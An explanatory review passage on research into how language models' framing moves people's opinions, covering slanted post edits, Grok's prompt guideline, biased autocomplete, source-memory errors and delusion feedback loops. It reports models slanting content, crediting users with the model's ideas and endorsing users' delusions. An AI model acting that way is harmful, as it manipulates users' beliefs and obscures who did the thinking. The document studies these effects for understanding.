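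Some of the reversals are classifier errors. The classifiers mislabelled about 18 percent of human posts on feminism and 17 percent of human arguments on gun control, so Luna's rates on those topics may partly be measurement error. Such errors can't easily explain Gemma's 61 percent on feminism, or why the reversals went so heavily in one direction. The experiment also had no human editors, who might shift the text in the same direction if asked to make an angry tweet more engaging.

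### How small shifts could add up

A shift of a few hundredths in one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked what would happen if many people on a network used the same tool, read one another's edited posts and changed their minds a little each time. They extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of how opinions spread, in which people combine their starting opinion with the opinions they see around them:

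*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they give to their starting opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of person *j* on person *i*, and each person's incoming influences add up to 1. The function *f* represents the edit, so people respond to each other's edited posts and not to the opinions behind them. In its simplest form,

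*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

The tool leaves an opinion of ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards ν, more strongly when *m* is smaller. In effect, everyone gains an extra contact whose opinion is always ν.

Suppose that all users are identical, with a starting opinion of 0.5 and a stubbornness of 0.2, and that the tool has *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.7. The first edited posts express 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. After reading them, each user moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. The next posts start from 0.516 and the tool raises them to about 0.534, which brings the users to about 0.528. The opinions stop moving when another round would leave them where they are:

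*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.07)

0.28*x* = 0.156

*x* ≈ 0.557

One edit moves an opinion by 0.02, but the users end up 0.057 from where they started, nearly three times as far. The general formula for this amplification is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With the numbers above, the factor is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86. It exceeds 1 whenever *m*(1 − λ) > λ. If the users' stubbornness were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the factor would be about 0.91, and the final shift would be slightly smaller than the shift from a single edit. The tool can't move users past 0.7, however easily they are swayed, because at that point it stops changing their posts.

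The general formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn, the tool edits every post, and influence is balanced, meaning that the influence each person has on others adds up to 1, as does the influence they receive. In the worked case, if only 60 percent of each user's contacts used the tool, the final opinion would be about 0.539 instead of 0.557.

The whole approach also assumes that readers take an edited post as the author's sincere opinion and never discount it for sounding generated. It assumes that they average what they read in every round, that the tool stays the same, and that no outside event intervenes. Experiments, rather than this model, are needed to measure how much generated text changes real people's opinions.

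Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in simulations on real networks of up to about 108,000 users. They let stubbornness vary slightly between users, had only some users adopt the tool, and replaced the straight-line formula with the shifts they had measured for Gemma 3 12B. As more users on the Twitter network adopted the tool, the average opinion on abortion moved further in favour. In the most extreme setting, the final shift was 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit.

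The simulations used real connections between users, but the researchers made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. A high multiple can also mean a small change if the single edit had very little effect. The shifts in the simulations came from Gemma, which reversed many more posts than Luna did. The simulations show that amplification is possible under plausible conditions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that measuring it would take a large study on a real platform.

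### An angle that comes from the platform

An added angle can also come from the operator, the company that builds a product on a model and writes its standing instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested this by adding a political viewpoint to Gemma's instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the edits became less favourable to abortion and eventually unfavourable.

They then examined a real feature, the "Explain this post" button on X, which gives users context from Grok, the platform's model. X publishes the prompt behind the feature, so the researchers could run it through xAI's developer interface with Grok 4.1 Fast. They requested five explanations of each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online. Each explanation consisted of three short claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled all 1,170 claims as for abortion, against it or neutral.

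For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95 percent credible interval, 9 to 38). The corresponding gap for opposing claims was 4 points.

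The prompt contains four guidelines for a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the test. Only one accounted for the imbalance, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of approval.) Including this instruction raised the gap in supporting claims by 20 points, and without it neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

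This second comparison is stronger than the first because the posts and the judge stayed the same when the researchers removed the guideline. Pro-life and pro-choice posts may differ in ways that call for different context, and GPT-5.4 may label the two kinds of claim differently, but neither problem can easily explain why the gap shrank. The audit covers only one topic, posts from 2016 and one version of Grok.

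The guideline doesn't mention abortion or name a side. Presumably the model treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream view to challenge, which the guideline's writers may not have foreseen. A user who presses the button asks what a post means and receives three brief claims, with no sign that the platform asked the model to challenge mainstream views. In this case the user could read the instruction, because X publishes it. When an operator keeps its prompt private, outsiders can still measure a slant like this one, but they can't find its source by removing one guideline at a time.

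## How people's opinions move towards the model's framing

A person can publish a slanted edit without changing their own opinion. In the purchase experiment, altered summaries changed which products people said they would choose, but few people have firm views about unfamiliar products, such as a headset they have never used. Other researchers have tested whether a model's framing also changes opinions on questions such as the death penalty.

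### Writing with a one-sided autocomplete

This research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an online experiment in which 1,506 people answered a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media was good and to the other that it was bad.

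In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable model said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided writers. The effects were small by convention for both the favourable model (Cohen's *d* = 0.22) and the critical one (*d* = 0.19). The researchers asked about earlier opinions only at the end, because asking first might have committed people to a position. The groups' answers differed by 0.14 standard deviations, although random assignment should have made them alike, so the experiment had no reliable measure of what people thought beforehand.

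*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments for testing and then wrote without further help. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing while also answering questions on unrelated topics.

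The autocomplete group ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided group. The scale ran from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for not sure, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The average would shift by half a point if half the group moved one step towards the model and the rest did not move. The list of arguments had a smaller effect than the autocomplete.

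The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so it could track how each person's opinion changed. Each wrote about one of four issues, and the suggestions came from GPT-4. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026), the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. If someone typed "In my view", the model might suggest adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not change.

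Dolan reports that the shift in the first experiment occurred even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Williams-Ceci put it more loosely, telling him that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could describe an average over everybody. The average could have been the same even if the people who accepted nothing hadn't moved at all, provided the others moved by about two-thirds of a point. But a simple comparison with the control group might also understate the effect on those who accepted nothing, because they may have started out further from the model's position. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who probably disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions.

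About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, 10 percent of people whose view the model supported noticed an imbalance, compared with 30 percent of those it contradicted. Somebody who agrees with a one-sided argument may sincerely call it reasonable. People also rated the suggestions after writing, so some may have found them balanced because they were already persuaded.

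### Warnings before and after writing

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to help because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. One difference may be that a forewarned reader can look up a false claim but has to weigh an argument about cruel punishment. People also can't tell how much of their opinion came from the tool, so even those who believe the warning don't know how much to correct for its influence.

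The evidence that the warnings failed is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted. If the researchers divided people equally between writing unaided, suggestions alone, a warning before and a debriefing after, each group had about 275 people. With groups of that size, the researchers should be able to detect a warning that eliminated a half-point shift, but could easily miss one that reduced it by a fifth. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the messages didn't "reliably" reduce the influence, which is consistent with no effect or a small one.

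### What a planted bias leaves open

The autocomplete experiments show how susceptible people are to a biased assistant, but not how often an ordinary assistant changes their minds, because the researchers chose the bias and made it strong. In the 2023 experiment, 86 percent of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested took the intended side. To keep the model on that side, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without it, the model tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the other side. An ordinary autocomplete might therefore reinforce a writer's view more often than oppose it.

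A company could still deliberately bias a model. Mor Naaman, the senior author of the 2026 study, considers this more plausible now than in 2023. The guideline behind Grok's explanations on X had a similar effect, although it didn't specify one side to favor. These experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all several years old.

### Default accounts of two historical events

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested output in which nobody had planted a bias. Its sample of 1,912 people matched the United States population on several characteristics. Each person read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of minority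 groups.

The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers used survey data to give the model political opinions to adopt. The default version had no political instruction. All the generated summaries were factually accurate. After reading each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate or whether a curriculum should promote social justice. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

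| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries shift opinion by a tenth of a point, from 3.47 to 3.57. If opinions follow a roughly normal distribution, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning towards somewhat liberal. That description makes the change sound bigger than it is, because the two scores happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

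The effect also disappeared when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. Since an effect on the whole sample must come from at least one of the groups, it was probably too small to detect in them separately. It needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The evidence for the liberal summaries is stronger, since they moved all three groups by similar amounts. The conservative summaries had a detectable effect only on conservatives.

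### Wikipedia as a baseline, and the expert role

The comparison with Wikipedia can't show which text changed readers' opinions, because every group read a summary before answering the questions. GPT-4o may have made people more liberal, Wikipedia may have made them more conservative, or both may have shifted them in the same direction by different amounts.

Another reference point is the midpoint between the means for the two slanted versions, about 3.52. Measured from there, Wikipedia leans about as far one way as GPT-4o's default version leans the other. This midpoint isn't neutral either, because the liberal instruction may have had a stronger effect than the conservative one. Comparing the two slanted versions with each other needs no neutral baseline. Their readers differed by 0.31 points although GPT-4o wrote both accounts of the same events, which is good evidence that framing can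 change opinions without false statements.

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell contrasts Wikipedia, which emphasises transparency in its editing, with the opaque development of chatbots. This difference is a good reason to worry more about slant in a chatbot than in Wikipedia, though transparency doesn't make Wikipedia neutral.

The "default" summaries also differ from what an ordinary user would get, because the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a "historian and teacher". A teacher might draw out the lessons of a protest more than a reference work would. When Shu and colleagues used a simpler instruction that mentioned no expert role, GPT-4o's summaries of a range of similar events still tended to have a liberal framing, but the researchers didn't test how those summaries affected readers. Participants in the experiment also read finished summaries rather than asking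 a chatbot questions themselves. The experiment included no model newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### Why opinions move

Researchers have several explanations for these shifts, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Writing persuades the writer | Arguments have more effect on people who write with them than on people who only read them |
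| The model brings new arguments to mind | A list of the arguments works about as well as autocomplete, and suggested topics appear in people's own sentences |
| People trust an apparently neutral source | The same content has less effect when it seems to come from a source they trust less |
| People don't notice the slant | A warning weakens the effect |

Warnings about the slant did not stop people's opinions from moving, which suggests that failing to notice it isn't the only reason they move. A warned writer may still accept a premise in a particular sentence without noticing it, as listeners do when they accept what a speaker takes for granted (accommodation). Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear alongside each biased suggestion to have any effect.

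Self-persuasion has more support, because autocomplete changed opinions more than the list did. Psychologists have proposed different reasons why writing might change the writer's opinion. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because the inconsistency is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own words, much as they would infer somebody else's (self-perception theory). Writing for one side may also just keep that side's arguments in mind (biased scanning). Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

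But the people who read the list also wrote essays, so they too had a chance to persuade themselves. They did not get suggestions while writing. The autocomplete users may have seen the arguments more often, and each suggestion continued a sentence they had started. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Shu and colleagues' participants only read the summaries before answering, so an opinion shift does not always require writing.

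People's opinions probably also shift partly because the model gives them new arguments. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, using GPT-4o to sort the text into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical model's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the essays that people wrote with it. People had typed about half of that essay text themselves. Across all topics, the odds that people would write something of their own on a topic were 1.65 times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it.

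This last figure may exaggerate the model's influence. Autocomplete continues what a person has begun, so someone who starts writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The differences between the groups are more reliable evidence because the researchers assigned the models at random. People who used the critical model devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, although those essays include text they accepted from the model.

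Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just written with a one-sided assistant based on GPT-3. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves. Two people who disagreed with the suggestions felt moved to argue against them, so the suggestions influenced what they wrote about without persuading them. This doesn't explain why such a writer's opinion would move towards the model's. If writing an argument persuades the writer, writing a rebuttal should have the opposite effect.

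Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new arguments could explain the whole shift. They reasoned that convincing arguments would change an essay gradually, whereas the essays in their experiment leaned towards the model from the first sentence. But that sentence may already have included text the writer accepted from the model, so its slant is weak evidence of when the writer's opinion changed. Self-persuasion is also hard to separate from the effect of new arguments, because a writer who takes up a suggested idea and adds a personal example is both using a new argument and persuading themselves.

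The clearest evidence on trust comes from a task without any text. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Participants then saw another answer, from either an AI system or other people, and could change their own. The researchers sometimes mislabelled its source. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the two disagreed.

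| Actual source | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Human | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The label mattered more than the source. Trusting a program makes some sense when it was trained for a task that has a right answer, but judging the death penalty isn't such a task. Even so, the participants in the 2023 experiment seem to have trusted GPT-3 on a matter of opinion. 84 percent of those whose view it supported called it knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those it contradicted said it wasn't. A warning about bias should reduce such trust, so the failed warnings also count against trust as the explanation, but only if the people who were warned did trust the tool less.

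### Whether small effects add up

Karell calls the effects of the historical summaries modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. This is conjecture, because his participants read only two summaries and gave their opinions right after each one. The autocomplete experiments also measured only short-term effects.

Glickman and Sharot studied repeated exposure. Fifty people first judged sets of faces alone and called 49.9 percent of them more sad, which was almost exactly right. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer before seeing the answer of an AI system that leaned towards "sad". Their initial answers went from 50.7 percent "sad" in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4 percent in the last. Because they answered first, they couldn't have copied the system's answers and must have picked up its general tendency. A similar group who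 saw other people's answers showed no such drift.

The system called about 65 percent of the sets "sad". If people learn only to match their source, the participants had already moved most of the way to that rate and wouldn't have drifted much further. The network model of edited posts has a similar limit.

These were split-second perceptual judgements, and the system was an image classifier, not a language model. People have reasons for their opinions on strikes, and friends who disagree with them, but they have neither for an impression of 12 faces. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments is closer to ordinary use. They showed people images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which depicted white men, a bias nobody had planted. Afterwards, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2 percent of trials, up from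 32.4 percent. But the researchers measured the change in the same session and leave open whether any of their effects last.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes a long-term follow-up, although its conversations were deliberate attempts to persuade. In two of the experiments, talking to an AI system initially moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.4 to 3.3) remained 5 to 10 months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable donations, neither the AI system nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

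About a seventh of the AI system's effect on attitudes therefore survived. Whether repeated small effects add up depends partly on how fast each one fades, and a single follow-up doesn't show that. Suppose somebody reads one default summary a month on the same issue. Each adds 0.10 points at first, and a seventh of that remains after ten months. If the other six-sevenths vanish within days and the rest persists, the total shift just after the tenth summary is

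0.10 + 9 × 0.014 ≈ 0.23 points

If the effect fades at a steady rate instead, about 82 percent of it survives each month, and the total is

0.10 × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + … + 0.82⁹) ≈ 0.48 points

The second total is about as large as the shift from the planted autocomplete, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Both totals are based on a rate of fading taken from a different kind of persuasion, and on the assumption that the tenth summary moves the reader as much as the first. That assumption is doubtful if the shift comes from new arguments, because later summaries would mostly repeat arguments the reader has already seen. People also ask chatbots about many subjects, so only some of the answers they read would relate to any one opinion.

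## How people come to regard the framing as their own

A person whose opinion has moved towards a model's framing may still remember that the model suggested it. Suppose the user who asked for a note to the sister comes to believe that the sister wants space. The user can believe this without feeling that it is their own conclusion, and may or may not remember in a month that it came from the draft rather than from something the sister said.

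These don't always occur together. The people whose opinions shifted while they wrote with a one-sided autocomplete held a new view without knowing what had changed their minds. Heavy users in the essay trial were satisfied with text that didn't feel like theirs. A person can also wrongly remember coming up with an idea they think is bad.

When users forget that an idea came from the model, they lose a reason to check it. A user who remembers that the model brought up boundaries can ask what it based the idea on, which was twelve words about a missing reply. Users are more likely to look for reasons to support the idea if they think it was their own.

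People easily find such reasons, even for choices they never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes mentioning a feature that only that face had. A user who has accepted a draft might similarly explain why the note talks about boundaries. The explanation would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that the user held the view before reading the draft.

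### Claiming other people's ideas

Source memory is memory of where an idea came from, rather than of the idea itself. According to the source-monitoring framework, the main theory of how source memory works, people infer a source from features of the memory, such as how something looked or sounded, where they were, and how much thinking they did. If those features are faint, people rely on cues such as how familiar the idea feels.

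These inferences sometimes lead people to claim somebody else's idea in good faith, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism. In the standard experiment, from Brown and Murphy (1989), people take turns suggesting solutions to a problem, and later each tries to recall only their own. They regularly include other people's. Pacific Standard describes an experiment by Marsh and Bower in which people who played the word game Boggle with a computer also later claimed some of its words.

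People are much more likely to remember someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on improving it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four think of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paperclip and a button. The students then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others in their minds, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, 27 of them tried to recall their own ideas. On average, they claimed about 1.4 of the 12 ideas from other people that they had improved, compared with 0.5 of the 12 they had pictured and 0.3 of the 12 they had left alone.

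Perfect and Stark tested whether people claim ideas they have improved because they adapted them to their own lives. They asked students to improve some ideas to suit themselves and others to suit an adult over 65. This made no difference to how often the students wrongly claimed the ideas as their own. In earlier work by the same group, picturing an idea that somebody else had improved didn't increase these errors either, so they seem to come from the work of improving the idea. Improving an idea takes the same kind of thinking as inventing one, and people may later mistake the memory of improving it for a memory of inventing it. Offering people money to avoid such errors didn't eliminate the effect.

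People also give their own ideas away. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) asked people to recall a partner's ideas as well as their own. People mistook their own ideas for the partner's more often than they mistook the partner's for their own, so forgetting a source doesn't automatically favour oneself. But in an earlier experiment that Hollins and colleagues review, this was true only of ideas people had not improved. They claimed ideas they had improved more often than they gave them away.

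This suggests that chatbot users are more likely to misremember a framing as their own if they work on it than if they only read it. Someone who takes the suggestion about boundaries, adds an example from last Christmas and softens the wording is doing much the same thing as the students who improved ideas.

### The AI Memory Gap

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 184 people problems such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Each person worked on eight problems, supplying five ideas of one to three keywords for each, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini for half the ideas and half the sentences, so everyone produced all four combinations of human and AI ideas and sentences. They had to paste in the chatbot's text and could edit it only by deleting parts.

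About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they hadn't written. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about writing the sentence. The table gives the estimated percentages. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows how often people said AI had helped with the idea.

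| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Said AI helped with the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4 | 91.5 | 7.6 |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7 | 79.0 | 37.7 |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0 | 80.0 | 36.0 |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3 | 89.2 | 79.3 |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own about 62 percent of the time, a higher error rate than random guessing would have produced.

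Zindulka and colleagues report many of these differences as changes in odds, which are easy to misread. Using the chatbot for the idea alone reduced the odds of being right about the sentence by 65 percent. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so for people who worked without AI they were

0.915 / 0.085 ≈ 10.8

A fall of 65 percent leaves 35 percent of that:

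10.8 × 0.35 ≈ 3.8

To turn odds back into a percentage, divide them by themselves plus one:

3.8 / 4.8 ≈ 0.79

Accuracy therefore fell from 91.5 to 79 percent. Accuracy about the idea fell from 92.4 to 37.7 percent, a 95 percent drop in the odds of being right.

### Why mixed work confused people most

People did worst when the idea and the sentence had different sources, and the last column of the table suggests why. Their answers about the idea depended almost as much on who had written the sentence as on where the idea came from. When they wrote the sentence themselves, taking the idea from the chatbot raised the share of "AI" answers by 30 points. When the idea was their own, having the chatbot write the sentence raised it by 28 points.

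Participants saw only the sentence during the test, and 58 percent mentioned writing style as a clue. Someone who recognises their own phrasing may conclude that the idea was theirs too. This inference is correct whenever the idea and the sentence have the same source, even if the person remembers nothing about either. Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping AI use consistent from start to finish because this supports memory, but some of the benefit may come from people guessing correctly based on style.

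They reply that people must have remembered something, because people identified the source of the sentences correctly far more often than the 50 to 55 percent that other studies report for spotting generated text. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since people presumably know their own style better than a stranger's. A statistical model that separates memory from guessing estimates that people remembered the source of 39 percent of the ideas they recognised and 62 percent of the sentences. When they had to guess, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the chatbot. A frame is more like an idea than a sentence, so a user who has forgotten where it came from will probably tend to claim it.

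Some of the claims may have been partly justified, because the experiment recorded which tool people used rather than who had the idea. If a participant typed their own idea into the chat and pasted back the chatbot's version, it would count as made with AI.

People were also too confident. When they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they rated their confidence about its source at 80 out of 100, but the rating barely predicted whether they were right. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by a factor of 1.12 for ideas and 1.06 for sentences. For ideas, someone who got 60 percent right would guess about 67 percent.

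Zindulka and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. The errors arise in human memory, so a more capable model wouldn't obviously reduce them. A model that imitates the user's style better might increase them by removing a clue to who wrote what. The study also used problems chosen to avoid strong emotions or opinions, and people may remember more accurately who introduced an emotionally charged idea, such as that their partner is selfish.

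### When the model gives the user the credit

The chatbot in that experiment had no instruction to flatter anyone. In *Dead Cognitions*, Tuor (2026) argues that ordinary chatbots add to the confusion by crediting users with ideas that the model developed, which he calls attribution laundering. It differs from flattery because it tells users that they came up with an idea, rather than that the idea is good. For example, a user types a vague thought, the model works out a conclusion from it, and the reply introduces that conclusion with a phrase such as "building on your insight".

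Tuor compares two replies to a muddled prompt. One tells the user they may be conflating two issues and offers to separate them. The other begins, "You're touching on a really important tension here", and offers to draw out what the user was getting at. He thinks raters would nearly always prefer the warmer reply, so training on their preferences would teach models to write that way. Users would then find the conversations valuable, use the models more and become worse at noticing who did the thinking.

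This is a hypothesis, and the essay contains no data on how often models do this or how it affects users. It includes an example of sorts, because Tuor wrote it with Claude and coloured the text to show who contributed what, marking 28 percent of the characters as his and 72 percent as Claude's. In one of his published prompts, he says that Claude had credited him with spotting a gap in the literature that Claude had found. In the same prompt, he complains that Claude had mislabelled his idea of colour-coding the text. Those mistakes run in opposite directions, so they show that credit is hard to assign, not that models systematically give it to users.

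Phrases like "as you suggested" can also be innocent. Teachers use them to encourage students, and most adults know they can be a courtesy. Sometimes the user really was close to the idea. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people claimed as their own most of the chatbot ideas they had put into their own words, so this kind of error can happen without misleading credit. We don't yet know whether such credit makes it more common.

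Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the same idea in a reply that credits the user, the model or nobody. They would need to save what each person had written beforehand, so that raters who don't know which version the person read can judge whether the idea was already there. A week later, they would ask each person whether they agree with the idea, whether it feels like their own, and where it came from. If Tuor is right, people who read the version crediting them should falsely claim the idea as their own more often than people who read the version crediting nobody.

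That experiment wouldn't show how often models misplace credit in real conversations. Researchers would have to check a large sample of chats, perhaps by tracing ideas automatically. To test the claim about training, they would have to ask raters to choose between replies that differ only in who gets the credit.

### Feedback loops in long conversations

In a long conversation, a user can adopt and repeat a model's idea, and the model can then build on the user's version. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed this process in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the participants came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Ten mainly used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient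 or that they had discovered a great scientific theory.

A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It applied the label to 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots'. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how a delusional message affects the messages that follow it, along four paths. Chatbots can influence users, users can influence chatbots, and each can influence its own later messages. In their model, the influence of a single message after *n* turns is

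β × e^(−λ*n*)

where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. The influence of successive messages adds up.

| Path | Initial strength β | Half-life, in turns | Average total influence | How long elevated influence persisted, in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 9 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 10 |
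| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 17 |

Each half-life describes the influence of a single message. The durations in the last column are longer because new delusional messages keep renewing the influence of earlier ones. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer, and its effect on its own later messages was the largest on average.

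The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so an influence of 0.38 multiplies the odds by e^0.38, or about 1.5. With no other influence, a typical user had about a 5 percent chance of endorsing a delusion in a given message. The average influence from the chatbot would raise that to about 7 percent. The average influence of a typical chatbot's own earlier messages would raise its chance from about 7 to about 19 percent.

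If the same is true of milder frames, a model that describes a missing reply as a boundary once may keep doing so even if the user doesn't adopt the frame. Each repetition would give the user another chance to adopt it. But Mehta and colleagues studied endorsements of delusions, and ordinary advice may be different.

The method can show that one kind of message tends to come before another, but not that one causes the other. Suppose a user spends an evening discussing a mystical theory. Delusional messages from both sides will cluster in that evening, so the chatbot's messages will predict the user's even if the user would have written the same things to a chatbot that disagreed. The labelling may add to the clustering, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. The model also labelled users' messages less accurately than chatbots',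 which makes the two sides harder to compare.

Adding the path from chatbot to user improved the model's predictions far more than chance would explain, but with about 181,000 user messages, even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant. On average, the addition raised the probability the model assigned to each user message's actual label by only about 0.8 percent. The logs are therefore consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish how much of these people's beliefs came from the chatbot. An experiment could establish that, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

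### Distorted beliefs and judgements in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at a much broader sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. About 60 percent of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The table summarises the levels for beliefs and value judgements.

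| Level | Beliefs about reality | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | The model helps users clarify their own values |
| Mild | The model lets a minor factual error pass | Users occasionally ask for its opinion but make up their own minds |
| Moderate | The model supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Users regularly rely on it to decide what is right or wrong |
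| Severe | The model confirms a delusion or makes up information | Users systematically leave moral judgement to it |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but above one in 10,000. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1 percent in software development. Sharma and colleagues found the most risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which include personal messages like the note to the sister.

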